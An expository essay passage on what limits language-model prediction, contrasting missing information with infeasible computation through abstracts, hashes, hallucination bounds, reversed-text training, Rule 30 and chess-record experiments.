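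A later commenter under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* also defended Yudkowsky on this point, reading the post as being about the direction in which training pushes a model that has already reached human level, with examples where it obviously pushes beyond human ability. This fits some of his examples but not the hash list. With random 128-bit plaintexts, a model that gets slightly better at attacking the hash has almost exactly the same loss as before, so training has nothing to reinforce. With PINs, training could reward a model for testing more candidates, but that only means running the hash function forwards many times, which the author's own computer could do in well under a second.

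A model's failure on the infeasible parts of a text does not limit how well it can predict the rest. Suppose the opponent in Christiano's game plays rock 40% of the time and the other two moves 30% each. A player who notices this can win 40% of the rounds by always playing paper, without decrypting anything. One sceptic in the discussion missed this, arguing that a perfect predictor would have to factor RSA numbers that appear online, and took this as a sign that talk of extremely good predictors was irrelevant to real models. The reply was that a system does not need to reverse hashes to be dangerous.

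## A summary printed before the document it summarises

Most scientific papers begin with an abstract that summarises what the authors did and found. The authors know their results when they write it, but a predictor that reads from left to right has to predict those results before it has read anything about them. Suppose an abstract says that a drug lowered patients' blood pressure by 7 points. If the title and the opening sentences leave 16 figures equally likely, the predictor's loss on the "7" is 4 bits, and no amount of computation can reduce it because the information needed to narrow down the figures is missing from the text so far.

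A summary printed before its document is hard to predict for the same reason as a hash printed before its plaintext: it comes before the text it is derived from. Unlike the hash, the summary makes the later text easier to predict, which offsets most of the extra loss. When the results section repeats a figure from the summary, for example, the figure is already in the context, so predicting it adds almost no loss.

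### The chain rule

Let *A* be the abstract and *B* the body of the paper. The probability of the whole paper splits into two factors in either order:

$$P(A,B) = P(A)\,P(B \mid A) = P(B)\,P(A \mid B)$$

Loss is the logarithm of 1 divided by a probability, so taking logarithms turns these products into sums of losses. Averaging over all the papers that might have been written then gives the chain rule for entropy:

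$$H(A) + H(B \mid A) = H(A,B) = H(B) + H(A \mid B)$$

*H*(*A*, *B*) is the total entropy of the paper, and *H*(*B* | *A*) is the entropy of the body given the abstract. The total is the same whether the abstract or the body comes first.

Suppose the body has 40,000 bits of entropy on its own and the abstract has 800. For a predictor that has read the body, the abstract has only 100 bits left, which come from choices the body leaves open, such as the wording and which findings to mention. Together they therefore have 40,100 bits. This total is the same in either order, so the body has 40,100 − 800 = 39,300 bits once the abstract is known.

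| Order on the page | First part | Second part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract, then body | 800 bits | 39,300 bits | 40,100 bits |
| Body, then abstract | 40,000 bits | 100 bits | 40,100 bits |

The abstract and the body share 700 bits of information, which add to the predictor's loss only once, in whichever part comes first. A 250-token abstract has an average loss of 3.2 bits per token at the start of the paper and 0.4 at the end. Putting the abstract first reduces the loss on the body by the same 700 bits, but the reduction is harder to see because it averages 0.056 bits per token over 12,500 tokens. Most of it falls on the few passages that restate the findings.

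A real predictor recovers the 700 bits only if it uses the abstract while predicting the body. Copying a figure is easy, but it is harder to infer from a claim that the drug succeeded what the tables will look like or which objections the authors will discuss. A predictor that ignored the abstract would have a loss of 40,000 bits on the body and 40,800 in total. The pressure to understand the abstract therefore comes from the predictor's loss on the body.

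If the summary is a one-way function of the document, understanding the text doesn't help a feasible predictor. Suppose the authors print their data in an appendix and put its SHA-256 hash in the abstract, so that readers can check their copy. A predictor with unlimited computation would need 256 bits for the hash and 256 fewer for the appendix, leaving the total at 40,100 bits. A feasible predictor can't use the hash to predict the appendix, so its total is 40,356 bits.

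A model that writes its own paper can make up a finding, put it in the abstract, and then write a body to match. Missing information therefore doesn't stop it from writing a realistic paper from left to right, whereas a one-way function would.

### Spreading probability over what the text might say

With missing information, the best a predictor can do is to give each possible continuation the probability that it deserves. Suppose 60% of trials of a certain kind find that the drug works, and nothing before the key sentence of the abstract separates the successes from the failures. A predictor that gives success a probability of 60% has an average loss of

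$$0.6 \log_2 \frac{1}{0.6} + 0.4 \log_2 \frac{1}{0.4} \approx 0.97 \text{ bits}$$

A predictor that gives success a probability of 99% has an average loss of

$$0.6 \log_2 \frac{1}{0.99} + 0.4 \log_2 \frac{1}{0.01} \approx 2.67 \text{ bits}$$

The confident predictor saves 0.7 bits when the drug works and loses 5.3 bits when it doesn't. Both predictors assign success the higher probability, so a test that counted only correct guesses would give them the same score.

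The first predictor is calibrated, meaning that events it assigns a 60% probability happen 60% of the time. Calibration alone does not make a predictor good. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) contrasts it with discrimination, the ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. A model that reports 60% confidence in every answer and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated but can't discriminate at all.

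Discrimination also lowers the loss. Suppose the title gives the drug's class, and half of the trials test a class that works 90% of the time while the other half test one that works 30% of the time. The overall success rate is still 60%. A predictor that always gives 60% and one that gives each class its own rate are both calibrated, but the first has an average loss of about 0.97 bits and the second about 0.68.

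Training on abstracts therefore rewards a predictor for learning how often each kind of finding follows each kind of opening, and for noticing clues that narrow the possibilities. Nobody has read enough papers to know these frequencies in every field, so a model could become better at this than any of the authors. But in the example the reward stops at 0.68 bits. Once the probabilities match the frequencies given everything in the context, a much more intelligent predictor would have the same loss. The authors could state the result with certainty only because they had seen the data. (Predicting a result from earlier research, before anyone has reported it, is a different skill, which a later section covers.)

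### Missing from the context, or from the training data too

A predictor can also use what it learned in training. A paper may report a trial in Ouagadougou without naming the country, but a model trained on a large part of the web can supply the country, because Ouagadougou appears many times in its training data as the capital of Burkina Faso. The model cannot learn the birthday of the trial's lead author if that date appears in neither the paper nor the training data.

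The strict definition of entropy does not separate computational barriers from informational ones. Every accurate text gives the same date after a particular person's name and "was born on", so the entropy is zero, and a predictor that happened to contain the right date would have no loss. For a predictor that has to learn its facts, the entropy given both the context and the training data is more useful. If all 365 dates are equally likely, this is about 8.5 bits for a birthday that appears in neither, and unlimited computation would not reduce it.

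*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) examines missing facts of this kind as one cause of hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that models produce. In the paper, a fact is arbitrary if no pattern in the data would let a model infer it, as with most birthdays. If such a fact never appears in training, the model is missing information.

Another cause on their list, computational hardness, matches infeasible computation. Their example is a request to decrypt a message. If every such request in the training data is followed by an answer, a calibrated model that can't break the cipher will nearly always answer wrongly, because it has to spread its probability over the possible messages, as it does over the possible birthdays.

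The third cause, poor models, is only partly a matter of heavy computation. It includes failures to count the letters in a word, which some models avoid by spelling the word out first. It also includes models that can't use all of the text they are given. A trigram model, an older kind of language model, predicts each word from the previous two. Kalai and colleagues give the example of two sentences, "She lost it and was completely out of her mind" and "He lost it and was completely out of his mind". After "out of", a trigram model can't use the pronoun at the start, so it is wrong at least half the time. It lacks that information, but any model with a long enough context would have it. The list also includes errors in the training data and questions unlike those the data contains.

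### Birthdays that appear once

A calibrated predictor produces false statements when someone uses it to write. If it gives each of 365 possible birthdays the same probability and picks one at random, it will be wrong 364 times out of 365 on average. In May 2025, Adam Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

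They estimate how often this should happen from the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose question is answered exactly once in the data. Suppose the training data contain 1,000 statements of people's birthdays. Many repeat the birthdays of famous people, but 200 give a birthday that appears only once, perhaps in an obituary. The singleton rate is then 20%.

This rate also estimates how often a new statement will be about someone whose birthday is not in the data. If we remove one of the 1,000 statements at random, there is a 20% chance that it was a singleton, in which case the other 999 don't include that person's birthday. So about 20% of further statements from the same source should concern birthdays that are not in the data. I. J. Good published this method in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing.

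On those birthdays, a calibrated model can only guess. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect a model that has had only its initial training on text to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. Their theorem states that, with probability at least 99%,

$$E \;\ge\; s - \delta - \frac{2}{W} - \frac{6 \ln N + 35}{\sqrt{N}}$$

Here *E* is the probability that the model gives a false answer, *s* is the singleton rate and *N* is the number of training examples. *W* is the smallest number of wrong answers for any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The term δ measures miscalibration by comparing how much probability the model and the true distribution give to the answers that the model rates above a certain threshold.

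The correction for *N* is large unless there is a lot of data. With a singleton rate of 20%, perfect calibration and a million birthday statements, the theorem guarantees an error rate of at least about 7.7%. With 100 million statements, the minimum rises to about 18%. For the 1,000 statements in the example, the theorem guarantees nothing, although 20% is still a reasonable estimate of the error rate.

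The theorem assumes that each question has one correct answer, chosen uniformly at random and independently of the answers to other questions, and that there is only one way to write it. It also assumes that the training data contain no errors and that questions appear with the same frequencies in use as in training. "I don't know" counts as a valid answer, and the training data may include it.

The proof relies on the fact that a training algorithm's output can't depend on answers it never saw. We can therefore treat those answers as if someone chose them at random after training, so a more intelligent algorithm would be no better at matching them. The bound is nearly tight, because a model that memorised every answer in the data and spread its probability evenly over the possible answers to other questions would be calibrated and have an error rate close to the singleton rate.

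Kalai and colleagues argue that training keeps δ small because miscalibration increases the loss, as it did for the confident predictor of drug trials. Suppose a model gives too much total probability to the answers above the threshold. Scaling all those probabilities down slightly would reduce its loss, and δ is the rate at which the loss changes with the scaling. So if a model can make such simple adjustments, training should remove most of the miscalibration. OpenAI's measurements fit this. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after its initial training, and less so after reinforcement learning, which optimises a different score.

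### Objections to the singleton bound

The bound does not make hallucination inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program could answer from a fixed database and respond "I don't know" to everything else. It would make no errors but would be badly calibrated as a model of text. In practice, a model also has to detect which of its answers are likely to be wrong. Yona and colleagues collected published tests of this on factual questions. Given a random pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, models typically assign higher confidence to the correct one in only 70% to 85% of cases. In their simulation of a model near the lower end of that range, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% required withholding 52% of the correct answers.

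Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) raise a harder problem for the singleton rate as an explanation in an updated version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They note that references to books and articles should have a low singleton rate, because authors, publishers and other writers mention the same works repeatedly. Yet models have often made up references. This doesn't contradict a lower bound, but it means that something other than unseen facts causes many of the errors. They suggest that neural networks may store titles less reliably than a database does.

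Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, offer an explanation of hallucination that doesn't depend on unseen facts. They consider a model that has seen every fact of some kind, such as every valid book number, and must judge whether a given claim is one of them. Its memory is too small to store the facts exactly. They prove that if facts are rare among plausible claims, the model minimises its average loss by being confident in every fact and equally confident in some false claims. For a system that never rejects a fact, halving the share of false claims it accepts takes one more bit of memory per fact, so reducing that share from one in a thousand to one in a million takes about ten more. A larger memory would remove these errors, though from outside they look the same as errors caused by missing information.

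Other critics question the assumption that unseen facts are arbitrary. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) present an earlier version of the theorem, in which every statement absent from the training data is equally likely to be true. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) show in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* that this assumption leaves a model almost no chance of stating a new truth. They instead assume a set of candidate statements that the data make plausible but neither confirm nor rule out. If each candidate has a 50% chance of being true, a model that proposes them will make, on average, one discovery for every hallucination.

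They then trained models to propose materials with given properties and changes to DNA with given effects, and varied how many of the training facts appeared only once. When more facts appeared only once, the models made more correct proposals on test data that postdated their training. This suggests the birthday is an extreme case. The findings in an abstract are rarely as arbitrary as a birthday, because the subject and the title make some findings more plausible than others.

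Calibration may also matter less than the original theorem suggested. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, keep the assumption that unseen statements are equally likely to be true, and show that any model that produces statements outside its training data will, with high probability, hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated. They also note that this framework defines a "fact" as a statement that the source of the training data could produce, so for a model trained on Wikipedia, a true statement that Wikipedia lacks would count as a hallucination.

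### Reading the document first

Letting the predictor read the paper before the abstract removes most of the barrier. In the earlier example, the loss on the abstract falls from 800 bits to 100. A model that can fill gaps using the text on both sides gets the same benefit. If someone blanks out the "7" in the abstract and lets the model see the results section, the 4 bits of loss on that figure disappear. The model only needs to use the later text, and may well be worse at science than one that has to predict the abstract first.

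Later text helps only if it contains the missing information. The 100 bits that come from the authors' choices remain, and so does the loss on a birthday that the paper never mentions. A model with a search engine could look up the birthday if someone had published it, which would again reduce the loss by supplying information.

The change in total loss when part of a document is moved distinguishes an informational barrier from a computational one. Moving the abstract to the end lowers the loss on the abstract by 700 bits but raises the loss on the body by the same amount, so the total is unchanged. Moving a hash after its plaintext makes the hash easy to predict and lowers a feasible predictor's total loss. The loss on the moved part falls in both cases, so that fall alone does not identify the barrier.

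## The same record written in two orders

If we print a record backwards, a predictor sees its parts in a different order, but by the chain rule the total entropy stays the same. Any difference in total loss is therefore a difference in excess:

$$L_{\rightarrow} - L_{\leftarrow} \;=\; D_{\rightarrow} - D_{\leftarrow}$$

Here *L* is the total loss on the record, *D* is the excess over the entropy, and the arrows stand for reading forwards and backwards. The entropy cancels out, so researchers can use this test without knowing its value. They train two copies of a model, one on the original text and one on the same tokens in reverse, and compare the total losses. If a gap remains after long training, missing information can't be the cause.

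Reversing a text moves loss from one token to another, so only the totals are comparable. *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models* (Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler, 2024) illustrates this with the 81 products of two single digits, written in the form 3 × 4 = 12. Reading forwards, a perfect predictor has a loss of 3.17 bits on each of the first two digits and none on the answer. Reading backwards, it starts with the final 2, which ends 12 of the 81 products and so has a loss of 2.75 bits. The 1 adds 1.58 bits, because it comes before the 2 in four of those 12 products. The second factor could then be 2, 3, 4 or 6, which adds 2 bits, and the first factor follows from the rest. The total is 6.34 bits, or log₂ 81, in both directions.

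The test can miss a barrier that affects both directions equally. A pseudorandom stream is as hard to predict from right to left as from left to right, so the gap would be zero even though nearly all of the loss is excess. A nonzero gap shows only that one kind of model, trained in one way, did better in one order. That order may be easier for every feasible predictor, or it may just suit the network's design or the training run.

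The comparison also has to use the same text in both orders. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* that the total is the same for any fixed reordering of the tokens, not just a reversal, and use the proof to check earlier experiments. Some experiments left out the start-of-text marker, so the first token had no proper prediction. Others built a new set of tokens from the reversed text, so the two models were not predicting the same sequence.

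### Predicting language backwards

Claude Shannon tried a version of this test on people in 1951. As Papadopoulos and colleagues recount, he found that guessing the previous letter of a text felt "subjectively much more difficult" than guessing the next one, but people scored only slightly worse at it.

Papadopoulos and colleagues repeated the comparison with language models. They trained a network of 405 million parameters on about 27 billion tokens of web text, with 256 tokens of context. In English, the loss was about 4.16 bits per token forwards and 4.19 backwards, a difference of 0.76%. In French, the difference was 2.65%. They also tested nine more languages, including Finnish, Vietnamese, Arabic and Tagalog, and the forward model had the lower loss in every one. They called this asymmetry the "arrow of time".

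The gap grew with context length and, for the most part, with model size. The smallest English model, with 4.9 million parameters, did slightly better backwards. Older, non-transformer networks showed a similar but smaller gap once they were large enough. To check that the tokens were not responsible, Papadopoulos and colleagues also built tokens from Greek and French text with the letters reversed, and the gap hardly changed. Luo and colleagues list building tokens from reversed text among the errors in earlier work, but the main comparison used one set of tokens for both directions, so their objection applies only to the check.

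Papadopoulos and colleagues propose an explanation based on the fact that a simple operation can have a complicated inverse. Suppose a text gives 20 random bits and then 20 new ones. The first new bit copies the first original bit, and each later one records whether the corresponding original bit differs from the one before it. Computing a new bit takes at most two of the original bits, but recovering the last original bit takes all 20 of the new ones. The researchers call the first operation sparse, and point out that the inverse of a sparse operation is usually less sparse. They suggest that people can teach and learn new language only if it changes what they already know in a sparse way. People read forwards, so language would evolve to be sparse in that direction, and a model predicting text backwards would have more to learn.

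They tested the idea on artificial data. Models first learned a sparse operation on 20 bits and then had to adapt to small changes in it. After six changes, the backward model's loss was about 5% higher than the forward model's. After two changes, the difference was smaller than the uncertainty. These results make the mechanism plausible, but nobody has shown that it causes the gap in English. It is also unclear whether a backward model of the same size is unable to represent what the forward model learns or just takes longer to learn it.

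Later experiments have reproduced the gap without settling its cause. Luo and colleagues trained 27 models on 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience papers. Some models read the tokens forward, some backward, and some in a shuffled order that was the same for every passage. The forward models did slightly better than the backward ones, and the difference grew with model size. Measured in standard deviations of the gap across passages, it rose from 0.19 at 124 million parameters to 0.67 at 774 million. The shuffled models did far worse than both, with gaps of more than two standard deviations at every size.

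Luo and colleagues attribute the losses of the models trained on scrambled text to attention, the part of a transformer that decides how much weight to give each earlier token. In ordinary text, trained models give extra weight to adjacent tokens and to those at the far end of the context, but scrambling puts related words at arbitrary distances. If this is right, a large gap can come from a mismatch between a text and the way a network tends to distribute attention. But guessing a word from scattered fragments may also take more computation for any predictor, so this experiment doesn't separate the two causes.

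In *LEDOM*, Yin, Cheng and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to models with 2 and 7 billion parameters, trained on 435 billion tokens of text, mathematics and code. The backward models learned more slowly and ended with a higher loss. They say this is because the words before a token are on average more informative about it than the words after it. That can't be true in terms of entropy, because the entropies of the tokens would then add up to less forwards than backwards, which contradicts the chain rule they cite in the same passage.

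Text has the same entropy per token in both directions, even though reversed English looks nothing like English. *Reversal Invariance in Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence per token to measure how much reversed text differs from ordinary text. The divergence is above zero for any language with a direction-sensitive grammar, so a reader can easily tell which way a text runs. This alone does not make the text harder to predict in one direction. Any difference in difficulty must come from some further limit on the predictor.

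### Primes and their product

With artificial records, researchers know the entropy of each part and can see where the excess arises. Papadopoulos and colleagues made 100 million lines, each with two different primes below 100,000, the smaller one first, followed by their product. They trained one model to read the lines forwards and another to read them backwards. Converted to bits, their results were:

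| Part of the line | Entropy forwards | Loss forwards | Entropy backwards | Loss backwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller prime | 13.0 | 13.0 | 0 | 0.03 |
| Larger prime | 12.5 | 12.5 | 0 | 12.1 |
| Product | 0 | 6.6 | 25.5 | 31.1 |
| Whole line | 25.5 | 32.0 | 25.5 | 43.3 |

The backward model learned to divide. Given the product and the larger prime, it assigned almost all of the probability to the smaller prime. But it got less than one bit of information about the larger prime from the product alone. It also had 5.6 bits of excess on the product itself, because it could not distinguish products of two such primes from other numbers.

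Papadopoulos and colleagues attribute much of the gap to the difficulty of factoring. There are only 9,592 primes below 100,000, and an ordinary computer can try them all in well under a second, so the barrier at this size is computation that is demanding but feasible. For primes of 300 digits, factoring would be infeasible. The forward model also had an excess of 6.6 bits, even though it only had to multiply, which any calculator can do. Both models did worse than feasible programs can, the backward one by 11 bits more than the forward one.

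### Eight steps of Rule 30

In the prime test, the forward model had not fully learned the easy direction. Finzi and colleagues found a case where it does, using Rule 30, one of the 256 elementary cellular automata. The rule switches a cell on if exactly one of two things is true: its left neighbour is on, or at least one of the cell itself and its right neighbour is on. In symbols,

$$\text{new} = \text{left} \oplus (\text{cell} \lor \text{right})$$

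where ∨ means "or" and ⊕ means "one or the other but not both". If 1 stands for on and 0 for off, three steps on a row of eight cells look like this. The row is a ring, so the last cell is the left neighbour of the first.

| Step | Row |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 |
| 1 | 0 0 1 1 1 0 0 0 |
| 2 | 0 1 1 0 0 1 0 0 |
| 3 | 1 1 0 1 1 1 1 0 |

On longer rows the pattern soon looks random, and the software package Mathematica has used the rule to generate random numbers.

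Finzi and colleagues applied eight steps to rings of increasing length. They trained transformers to predict the last row from the first, and the first from the last. The loss fell to the entropy in the forward direction but stayed above it in reverse, and the gap persisted as the rows grew.

They chose Rule 30 because transformers can learn to run it forwards. They wrote one step of a cellular automaton as a short program in RASP-L, a programming language whose operations a transformer can carry out. For each cell, the program combines the values of the cell and its two neighbours into a number from 0 to 7, then looks up the cell's new value in a list of eight. The functions that cryptographers use are too complicated for a transformer to learn this way, so a model trained on a real hash function would probably fail in both directions. The number of steps also matters. In the 48-step experiment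 described earlier, models made no progress on Rule 30 even forwards.

Finzi and colleagues describe Rule 30 as believed to be one-way. This is a conjecture, and it can't apply to a fixed number of steps like eight. The formula for the rule can be rearranged to give the left neighbour:

$$\text{left} = \text{new} \oplus (\text{cell} \lor \text{right})$$

So if we know a row and any two adjacent cells of the row before it, we can fill in the rest of the earlier row from right to left. For the last row in the table, there are four possibilities for the last two cells of the row above it. If we try each and work round the ring, three lead to a contradiction and the fourth gives 0 1 1 0 0 1 0 0, the correct row. Any row has at most four possible predecessors, so there are at most 4⁸ = 65,536 possible starting rows eight steps back. An ordinary program could list them quickly, however long the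 row. But the bound grows exponentially with the number of steps, so the argument does not settle the conjecture in general, when the number of steps grows with the length of the row.

*Local Nested Structure in Rule 30* (Rowland, 2006) uses the related property that Rule 30 is reversible in time if the right half of every row is off. Those cells provide the two known neighbours needed to work out the rest.

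The persistent gap therefore reflects the amount of computation needed, probably because going backwards takes more sequential steps than going forwards. Going forwards, each cell of the last row depends on only 17 cells of the first, and the network can work on all the cells at the same time. Going backwards by the method above, each cell depends on the one just filled in, so the chain of steps is nearly as long as the row, and the predictor has to repeat it for every step of the rule. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can't follow a chain that keeps getting longer. The reversal test alone would not have distinguished this from a truly one-way function, which could produce similar loss curves.

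### Chess games with the final board first

We cannot tell from a higher loss in one order whether the model learned more from it. Finzi and colleagues studied this using games from the chess website Lichess. They trained models of 1 to 160 million parameters on about 5 billion single-character tokens. One version of the data listed each game's moves and then its final position, and the other put the position first.

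A predictor that sees the moves first can work out the position by keeping track of the pieces, but one that sees the position first has to infer how the game got there. In an example game from Finzi and colleagues, a black knight goes from its starting square to c6, returns, and then goes to d7. The final position shows the knight on d7 but not its earlier move to c6. Different games can end in the same position, so the position doesn't fully determine the moves, but this missing information can't cause a difference in total loss between the two orders.

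With little training compute, the two orders gave the same results, probably because the models had learned only surface patterns. With more compute, the position-first order had higher time-bounded entropy, so it remained harder to predict. It also had higher epiplexity, which means the models had learned more structure from it.

To estimate epiplexity, Finzi and colleagues trained a second model, the student, on tokens drawn at random from the predictions of the first, the teacher. At each training step, they measured the difference between the student's and teacher's predictions in bits. The sum of these differences is approximately the length of a message that would let someone else rebuild the trained student from the same starting network. The message is short if the student has nothing to learn or learns everything in the first few steps. Putting a hash before its plaintext, rather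 than after it, would raise the loss but hardly increase this sum. For the chess games, the order with the higher loss also had the higher sum.

Finzi and colleagues then tested whether the additional structure was useful for other tasks. They took a 10-million-parameter model trained on each order and trained both on a further 50,000 examples of two new tasks. The first was to solve difficult chess puzzles by predicting the best moves. The second was to sort positions into nine classes, from a large advantage for Black to a large advantage for White, with the correct answers provided by the chess engine Stockfish. The two models were about equally accurate on the puzzles, but the position-first model was significantly more accurate at judging positions.

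This is direct evidence that a model can become more capable by learning to overcome a barrier that demands a lot of computation. The players produced the record without having to reconstruct the game from its final position, but a model that had to do this became better at judging positions. Finzi and colleagues suggest that inferring the moves forces a model to represent the position in more detail, and that judging the position uses the same representation.

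Some of the advantage may also come from a familiar format. Each example in the judging task begins with a position, and the model has to predict something from it. The position-first model had practised this, whereas the moves-first model had only seen positions at the end of a game. However, the puzzles were written as move sequences, which should have favoured the moves-first model if anything, and it did no better on them. A fairer test would make the position-first order easier without changing its format, for instance by training on games short enough for the moves to be obvious from the position, and see whether the advantage disappeared.

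A model does not always learn more from a harder order. Yin and colleagues found that backward language models had a higher loss than forward ones and did worse on most tests, even though they reversed the test questions to match the training. At 7 billion parameters, the backward model answered 39% of questions correctly on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, compared with 57% for the forward model. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the backward model scored 38% and the forward model 66%. Finzi and colleagues express the same reservation about epiplexity, their measure of how much structure a model has learned, because a given task may need none of that structure.

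## Text that depends on what its author left unstated

When a chess record begins with the final position, a predictor has to reconstruct a game that the players simply played, but the moves appear later in the record. Other texts depend on something that the author knew and revealed only at the end, or never. A mystery writer can choose the culprit before planting the clues, while a predictor has to infer the culprit from the clues.

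Ilya Sutskever has used the example of a detective novel since at least 2019. On the last page, the detective is about to name the culprit, and Sutskever argued that predicting the name takes "a fair amount of reasoning". The web page *Can LLMs Reason by Predicting the Next Word?* quotes a version of the example from his 2023 conversation with Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia. Finzi and colleagues point out that the novelist need not have done the same reasoning, because they may have picked the murderer first and then built a convincing story around the choice.

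### Working back from the clues

Let *z* be the unstated fact, here the identity of the culprit. The best prediction of the next token averages over the possible culprits:

$$P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \sum_z P(z \mid x_{<t})\, P(x_t \mid x_{<t}, z)$$

Here *x_t* is the next token and *x_{<t}* is the text before it. The last factor describes how a story with a given culprit continues. An author who knows the culprit *z* needs only this factor, but the predictor also needs the first factor, the probability of each culprit given the story so far.

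Suppose there are four equally likely suspects, and chapter three mentions that the cook has a key to the study. Authors of such novels include this detail 80% of the time when the cook is guilty, and 20% of the time as a false trail when someone else is. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the cook did it rises from 25% to

$$\frac{0.8}{0.8 + 3 \times 0.2} \approx 57\%$$

If the cook is guilty, the clue lowers the loss on the culprit's name from 2 bits to 0.8. If not, the loss rises to 2.8. On average, the clue reduces the loss by about a third of a bit. The predictor needs to know how to reason about keys and how often authors plant misleading clues.

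Predicting the culprit's name in a single detective novel does not show that a model has solved the case, contrary to Sutskever's claim. The model might have guessed, or learned that the culprit is often the least suspicious character. To show that it was using the clues, it would need a low average loss over many new novels, including ones that break the genre's conventions.

Whether the barrier is computational or informational depends on how the author constructed the plot. If the clues rule out everyone but the cook, the entropy of the culprit's name is zero, and the difficulty is the computation needed to deduce it. If the clues fit two suspects equally well until the detective produces a new letter, one bit of information is missing until then, and reasoning can't supply it. In a novel of 100,000 tokens, a loss of 2 bits on the name adds only 0.00002 bits per token to the average loss.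 But the culprit's identity also affects what characters say and do throughout the book, so a predictor that gives the culprit a high probability early can slightly reduce its loss on many other tokens.

### Three hidden cells

Finzi and colleagues built a small version of this problem with Rule 30, the cellular automaton from their reversal experiment. They ran the rule for four steps on a random row of 32 cells. They then deleted the first *h* cells of the starting row and trained a transformer to predict the whole last row from the remaining cells, trying every *h* from 0 to 5. Generating the data only requires running the rule and deleting some cells, but predicting the last row well requires accounting for what the deleted cells might have been.

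The loss settled at *h* bits per row. This is the entropy, because each of the 2^*h* ways of filling in the hidden cells produces a different last row. Under Rule 30, the rightmost difference between two starting rows moves one cell to the right at each step, so four steps can't erase it.

For *h* = 3 there are eight candidates. If the 29 visible cells are all off, they produce the following last rows:

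| Hidden cells | First seven cells of the last row |
|---|---|
| 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 |
| 0 0 1 | 0 0 1 0 0 0 1 |
| 0 1 0 | 0 1 0 0 0 1 0 |
| 0 1 1 | 0 1 0 0 0 1 1 |
| 1 0 0 | 1 0 0 0 1 0 0 |
| 1 0 1 | 1 0 0 0 1 0 1 |
| 1 1 0 | 1 0 0 0 1 1 0 |
| 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 0 1 1 1 |

Suppose the hidden cells were 1 0 1. Half the candidates have a 1 in the first cell of the last row, so the loss on that cell is 1 bit, and four candidates remain. Three of them have a 0 in the second cell, so the loss is 0.42 bits, and 1 1 1 is eliminated. The remaining three have the same values in the next three cells, so the loss on those is zero. Two of the three have a 0 in the sixth cell, so the loss is 0.58 bits. Those two differ in the seventh, where the loss is 1 bit. The total is 3 bits, and the one remaining candidate determines the other 25 cells. The total would be the same for any of the eight candidates, because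 the probabilities always multiply to 1/8.

These 3 bits of loss come from missing information, but getting the loss down to 3 bits takes a lot of computation. In four steps, the hidden cells can affect 11 cells of the last row. A predictor that calculated the other 21 cells and treated these 11 as coin flips would have a loss of 11 bits, so eliminating candidates reduces the loss by 8 bits per row.

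Each additional hidden cell doubles the number of candidates. The training computation needed to reach the floor grew exponentially with *h*, which Finzi and colleagues consider consistent with a model that runs every candidate through the rule and discards those that don't fit. This evidence is indirect because it comes from loss curves, not from examining the inside of the network. The estimated epiplexity also rose with *h*, so the models learned more structure when they had more to infer.

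This version of the experiment, which Finzi and colleagues call hard, is hard only for a small transformer. With five hidden cells, an ordinary program would have to update 32 candidate rows of 32 cells four times, or 4,096 cell updates. A cleverer program could also stop the work from growing exponentially as more cells are hidden. Each cell of the last row depends on only nine cells of the first, so the program could keep track of a few neighbouring cells at a time instead of complete candidates.

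### Hidden probabilities

In the easy version, the model can recover the hidden information without a search. Finzi and colleagues used eight symbols and generated sequences of 512 from Markov chains, which choose each symbol with probabilities that depend only on the previous symbol. Each sequence had its own random table of probabilities. The model saw this table before the sequence, but without the entries for *h* of the eight symbols.

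If the table includes the entries for the current symbol, the model can look up the probabilities of the next one. Otherwise it has to estimate them from the sequence so far. Suppose the entries for B are missing, B has occurred 20 times, and A has followed it 9 times. If every set of probabilities was equally likely to begin with, the best estimate that A comes next is

$$\frac{9 + 1}{20 + 8} \approx 36\%$$

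The first time B appears, the estimate is 1/8 for every symbol. By the end of the sequence, the average symbol has appeared about 64 times, so the estimates are much closer to the true probabilities. The missing information gradually becomes available if the model keeps count.

A three-layer transformer learned to do this. When the table was partly hidden, its final loss matched the theoretical loss of a predictor that looks up the probabilities it can see and estimates the rest. The model first learned to look up the visible probabilities, and later in training learned to estimate the hidden ones from the sequence. The estimated epiplexity was higher with a partly hidden table than with a complete or an entirely hidden one, as expected if the model had to learn both procedures.

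The generator never estimates, because it has the whole table. Training on its output nevertheless taught the model to estimate, so a predictor can learn procedures other than those that produced its data. A patient person could keep the same counts by hand, so the result does not show superhuman cognition.

Finzi and colleagues argue that this effect extends beyond models that read from left to right. Any model that assigns a probability to a finished text must account for all the hidden facts that could have led to it, while a generator can pick one and continue. For example, a variational autoencoder, another kind of generative model, has one network that produces data from hidden variables and another that infers the hidden variables from the data. Training uses both, but generating new samples requires only the first.

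They also conjecture that the best predictive program can be arbitrarily longer than the program that generated the data, even if the predictor is allowed somewhat more computation. With unlimited computation, this gap would disappear, because a short program could try every possible hidden input.

### Inferring the author

In ordinary writing, *z* can be the author's age, profession, native language or name. Writers already know these things about themselves. A predictor that infers them can adjust its probabilities for everything the person writes next, so inferring them helps with far more tokens than identifying a fictional murderer does.

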